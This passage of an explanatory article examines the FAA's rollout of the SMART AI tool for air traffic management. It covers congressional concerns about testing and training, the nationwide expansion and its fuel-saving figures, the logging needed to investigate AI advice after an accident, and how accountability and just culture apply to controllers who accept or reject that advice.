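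The controllers' union, NATCA, told Daleo that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART. Airlines did take part. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause the tool. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that frontline workers heard about the launch only days beforehand or not at all.

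The lawmakers also warned of overreliance, especially among overworked staff. They asked which models SMART uses, how it performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether the FAA had completed a safety risk assessment. They also asked whether the department classed SMART as "high-impact" AI. Under a White House budget office memorandum, that classification would require testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough training for operators.

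On 13 October, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They worried that the AI might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026). Hallucination is mainly a problem of language models, and the department describes SMART in terms of predictive analytics. If the department published what kind of models SMART contains, others could judge whether the concern about hallucination applies.

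The department replied publicly that people remain in charge. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI" that gives controllers additional help, as Shepardson reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026). The department added that SMART produces recommendations for experts to consider and does not manage aircraft in flight. This addresses the fear that software might take over separation, but not the questions about testing and training, because a manager can have full authority over a recommendation and still lack the means to judge it.

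Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who had called for SMART's suspension on the day it launched, said a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of his worries. He still signed the October letter and called for feedback from controllers and independently verified tests.

### From Washington to the whole country in seven weeks

Six days before the launch, Duffy had promised that AI would be "a slow roll into the airspace", as Ryan reported in *Duffy* (2026). The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation, lasting until about 20 December, would come before any national deployment. On 10 November, after 50 days, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres.

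The announcement included the first results. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, saving an average of about 80 gallons of fuel and 10 minutes each. That is fewer than four flights a day, with total savings of about 14,000 gallons and 30 hours. The announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

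These figures measure efficiency, and they leave out the recommendations that managers rejected. If SMART made 200 recommendations to get 180 reroutes, managers may have been accepting nearly everything, but if it made 2,000, they were rejecting most of its advice and the FAA should find out why. The figures also don't measure safety. Even if all 180 reroutes went smoothly, the true rate of problems could be as high as 1.7% (at 95% confidence).

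On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote to the FAA again. According to Ryan (2026) in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, they had still not received "any substantive information" proving that SMART had been properly validated. They asked for the validation data and the plans for handling an outage, raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment, and set a deadline of 30 November.

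The letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. *FAA Upgrade Called 'Absolute Failure' During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the stop lasted nearly five hours. The FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as a contributor, because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The timing alone is no reason to doubt this, but outsiders would find it easier to accept if they could see records of what SMART recommended that day and who acted on it.

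### Other systems with published results

Air Space Intelligence also makes Flyways, a tool that suggests routes to airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Alaska Airlines reported in 2021 that a six-month trial had saved about 480,000 gallons of fuel, and later adopted the tool. Dispatchers could accept or reject each suggestion. As with SMART, the main reported result was fuel saved, which is easy to measure and matters to an airline but doesn't show how well dispatchers caught poor suggestions.

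European organisations showed similar tools at a EUROCONTROL event in November 2026. These systems forecast delays, rearrange blocks of airspace, balance demand against capacity and detect errors when pilots read back instructions. Corry (2026), in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*, reports that participants discussed moving prototypes into live operations and presented validation results, but gives no figures for any of the tools.

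Most of these systems help to plan traffic hours ahead, when a poor recommendation is more likely to cause a delay than a collision. Planning is therefore a sensible place to start using AI, but good results there are weak evidence that a system would give good advice to a controller who has ninety seconds to act.

### What investigators need on record

Investigators could reconstruct Überlingen to the second because recorders had stored the pilots' voices, the radio calls, the radar picture and the TCAS orders. With AI advice, they need to establish what the system knew, what it displayed and what the operator did. EASA's 2024 concept paper asks applicants to record the data needed to explain a system's behaviour, and its interaction with the operator, after the event. For the two crossing aircraft, the record might look like this:

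| What to record | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Version 3.2, target separation 7 miles | Whether this was the version that had been tested |
| Inputs, with their age | Wind forecast three hours old | Whether the system had outdated data |
| Advice, confidence and warnings | Slow the northbound aircraft to 446 knots, no warning | Whether the advice was wrong |
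| What the screen displayed, and when | Advice at 14:02:10, reason hidden behind a button | Whether the controller had a fair chance to notice |
| The operator's response | Accepted at 14:02:14 without opening the reason | How long the controller took and what they looked up |
| Other sources | Radar, radio and telephone recordings | What the controller knew from elsewhere |

A log that contained only "accepted" would not show why the controller accepted the advice. The controller may have checked the radar and agreed, pressed the button out of habit, or been distracted by a radio call. Accepting after four seconds without opening the reason does not prove carelessness, since the advice may have matched what the controller already intended to do. Where a system treats silence as consent, as HAIKU's runway assistant does, the record must show whether the operator agreed or never saw the proposal.

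The system also has to store the explanation exactly as it appeared. If a language model writes the text, running it again after an accident may produce a different explanation. All the clocks must be synchronised, because a two-second error could reverse the recorded order of a warning and a response.

If the model is frozen, investigators can load the same version with the saved inputs and reproduce the advice. They can then remove an aircraft from those inputs or correct the wind data and see whether the advice changes. They can't do this if the system has kept learning since the accident and nobody saved its earlier parameters.

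SMART needs a longer record because its advice passes from specialists to the command centre and then to local managers. A controller may receive a rerouted flight with no sign that an AI system suggested the route. In their October letter, the lawmakers ask whether the FAA tracks which recommendations staff accept or override, and whether it enters them in the National Traffic Management Log. If it does, investigators could trace a reroute to its source. They could also count the bad recommendations that managers rejected, which would otherwise go unrecorded.

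Pilots and controllers have reason to be wary of such detailed records, because a log of every hesitation could help a manager build a disciplinary case as well as help an investigator understand an accident. ICAO's rules already restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than investigation. Logs of how pilots and controllers respond to AI advice need similar protection, or they may start choosing their responses based on how they will look in the log.

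### Blamed either way

An operator who has the final say over AI advice can be criticised for using it and for overruling it:

| | The advice was good | The advice was bad |
|---|---|---|
| The operator followed it | Nobody asks | "You should have checked" |
| The operator rejected it | "You ignored the system" | Nobody notices |

After an accident, everyone knows whether the system's advice was right, but the operator did not know this at the time. Any flaw in the system's explanation will also look more obvious afterwards than it did on the day.

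How an employer responds can also change what operators do. Suppose two controllers each receive 1,000 pieces of advice, 10 of them wrong. One checks carefully and rejects 8 of the wrong pieces, along with 30 correct ones by mistake. The other accepts everything, and so follows five times as much wrong advice. If the employer asked for a justification of every rejection, controllers would learn to stop checking, because the careful one would have to write 38 justifications and the other none.

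The TCAS rule removes this double bind by specifying in advance which instruction pilots must obey. A regulator could in theory do the same for AI advice on conflicts, but the operator would then no longer judge the advice, and responsibility would have to shift towards the developer and the employer. TCAS also has an unusually narrow task, with only a few possible manoeuvres in the last seconds before a collision, and no comparable rule could settle which of three airports a captain should choose.

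When a decision needs judgement, the relevant principle is "just culture", which is part of the EU's law on reporting aviation incidents. Staff should not be punished for actions or decisions that match their experience and training, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. A practical way to apply this principle is the substitution test, popularised by the psychologist James Reason, which checks whether a similarly qualified person would have done the same thing in the same situation. With good records, an employer could show ten other controllers a replay of the screen, mixed in with ordinary cases so that they do not know something went wrong. If seven of them accept the same bad advice, disciplining the controller who was on duty will not prevent another accident.

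Just culture does not stop prosecutors or the public from looking for someone to blame. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision killed the controller. A Swiss court later convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide. In the 737 MAX case, prosecutors charged one of the two Boeing technical pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

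With SMART, responsibility could be divided among the developer, the specialists in Washington, the command centre, the local manager and the controller. *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October Representative April McClain Delaney of Maryland asked the FAA to explain "who is accountable when something goes wrong". The department's assurance that people make the decisions does not establish which of them would be accountable for a bad one. An employer should assign that accountability in writing before a system enters service, because afterwards each party will be able to blame another.
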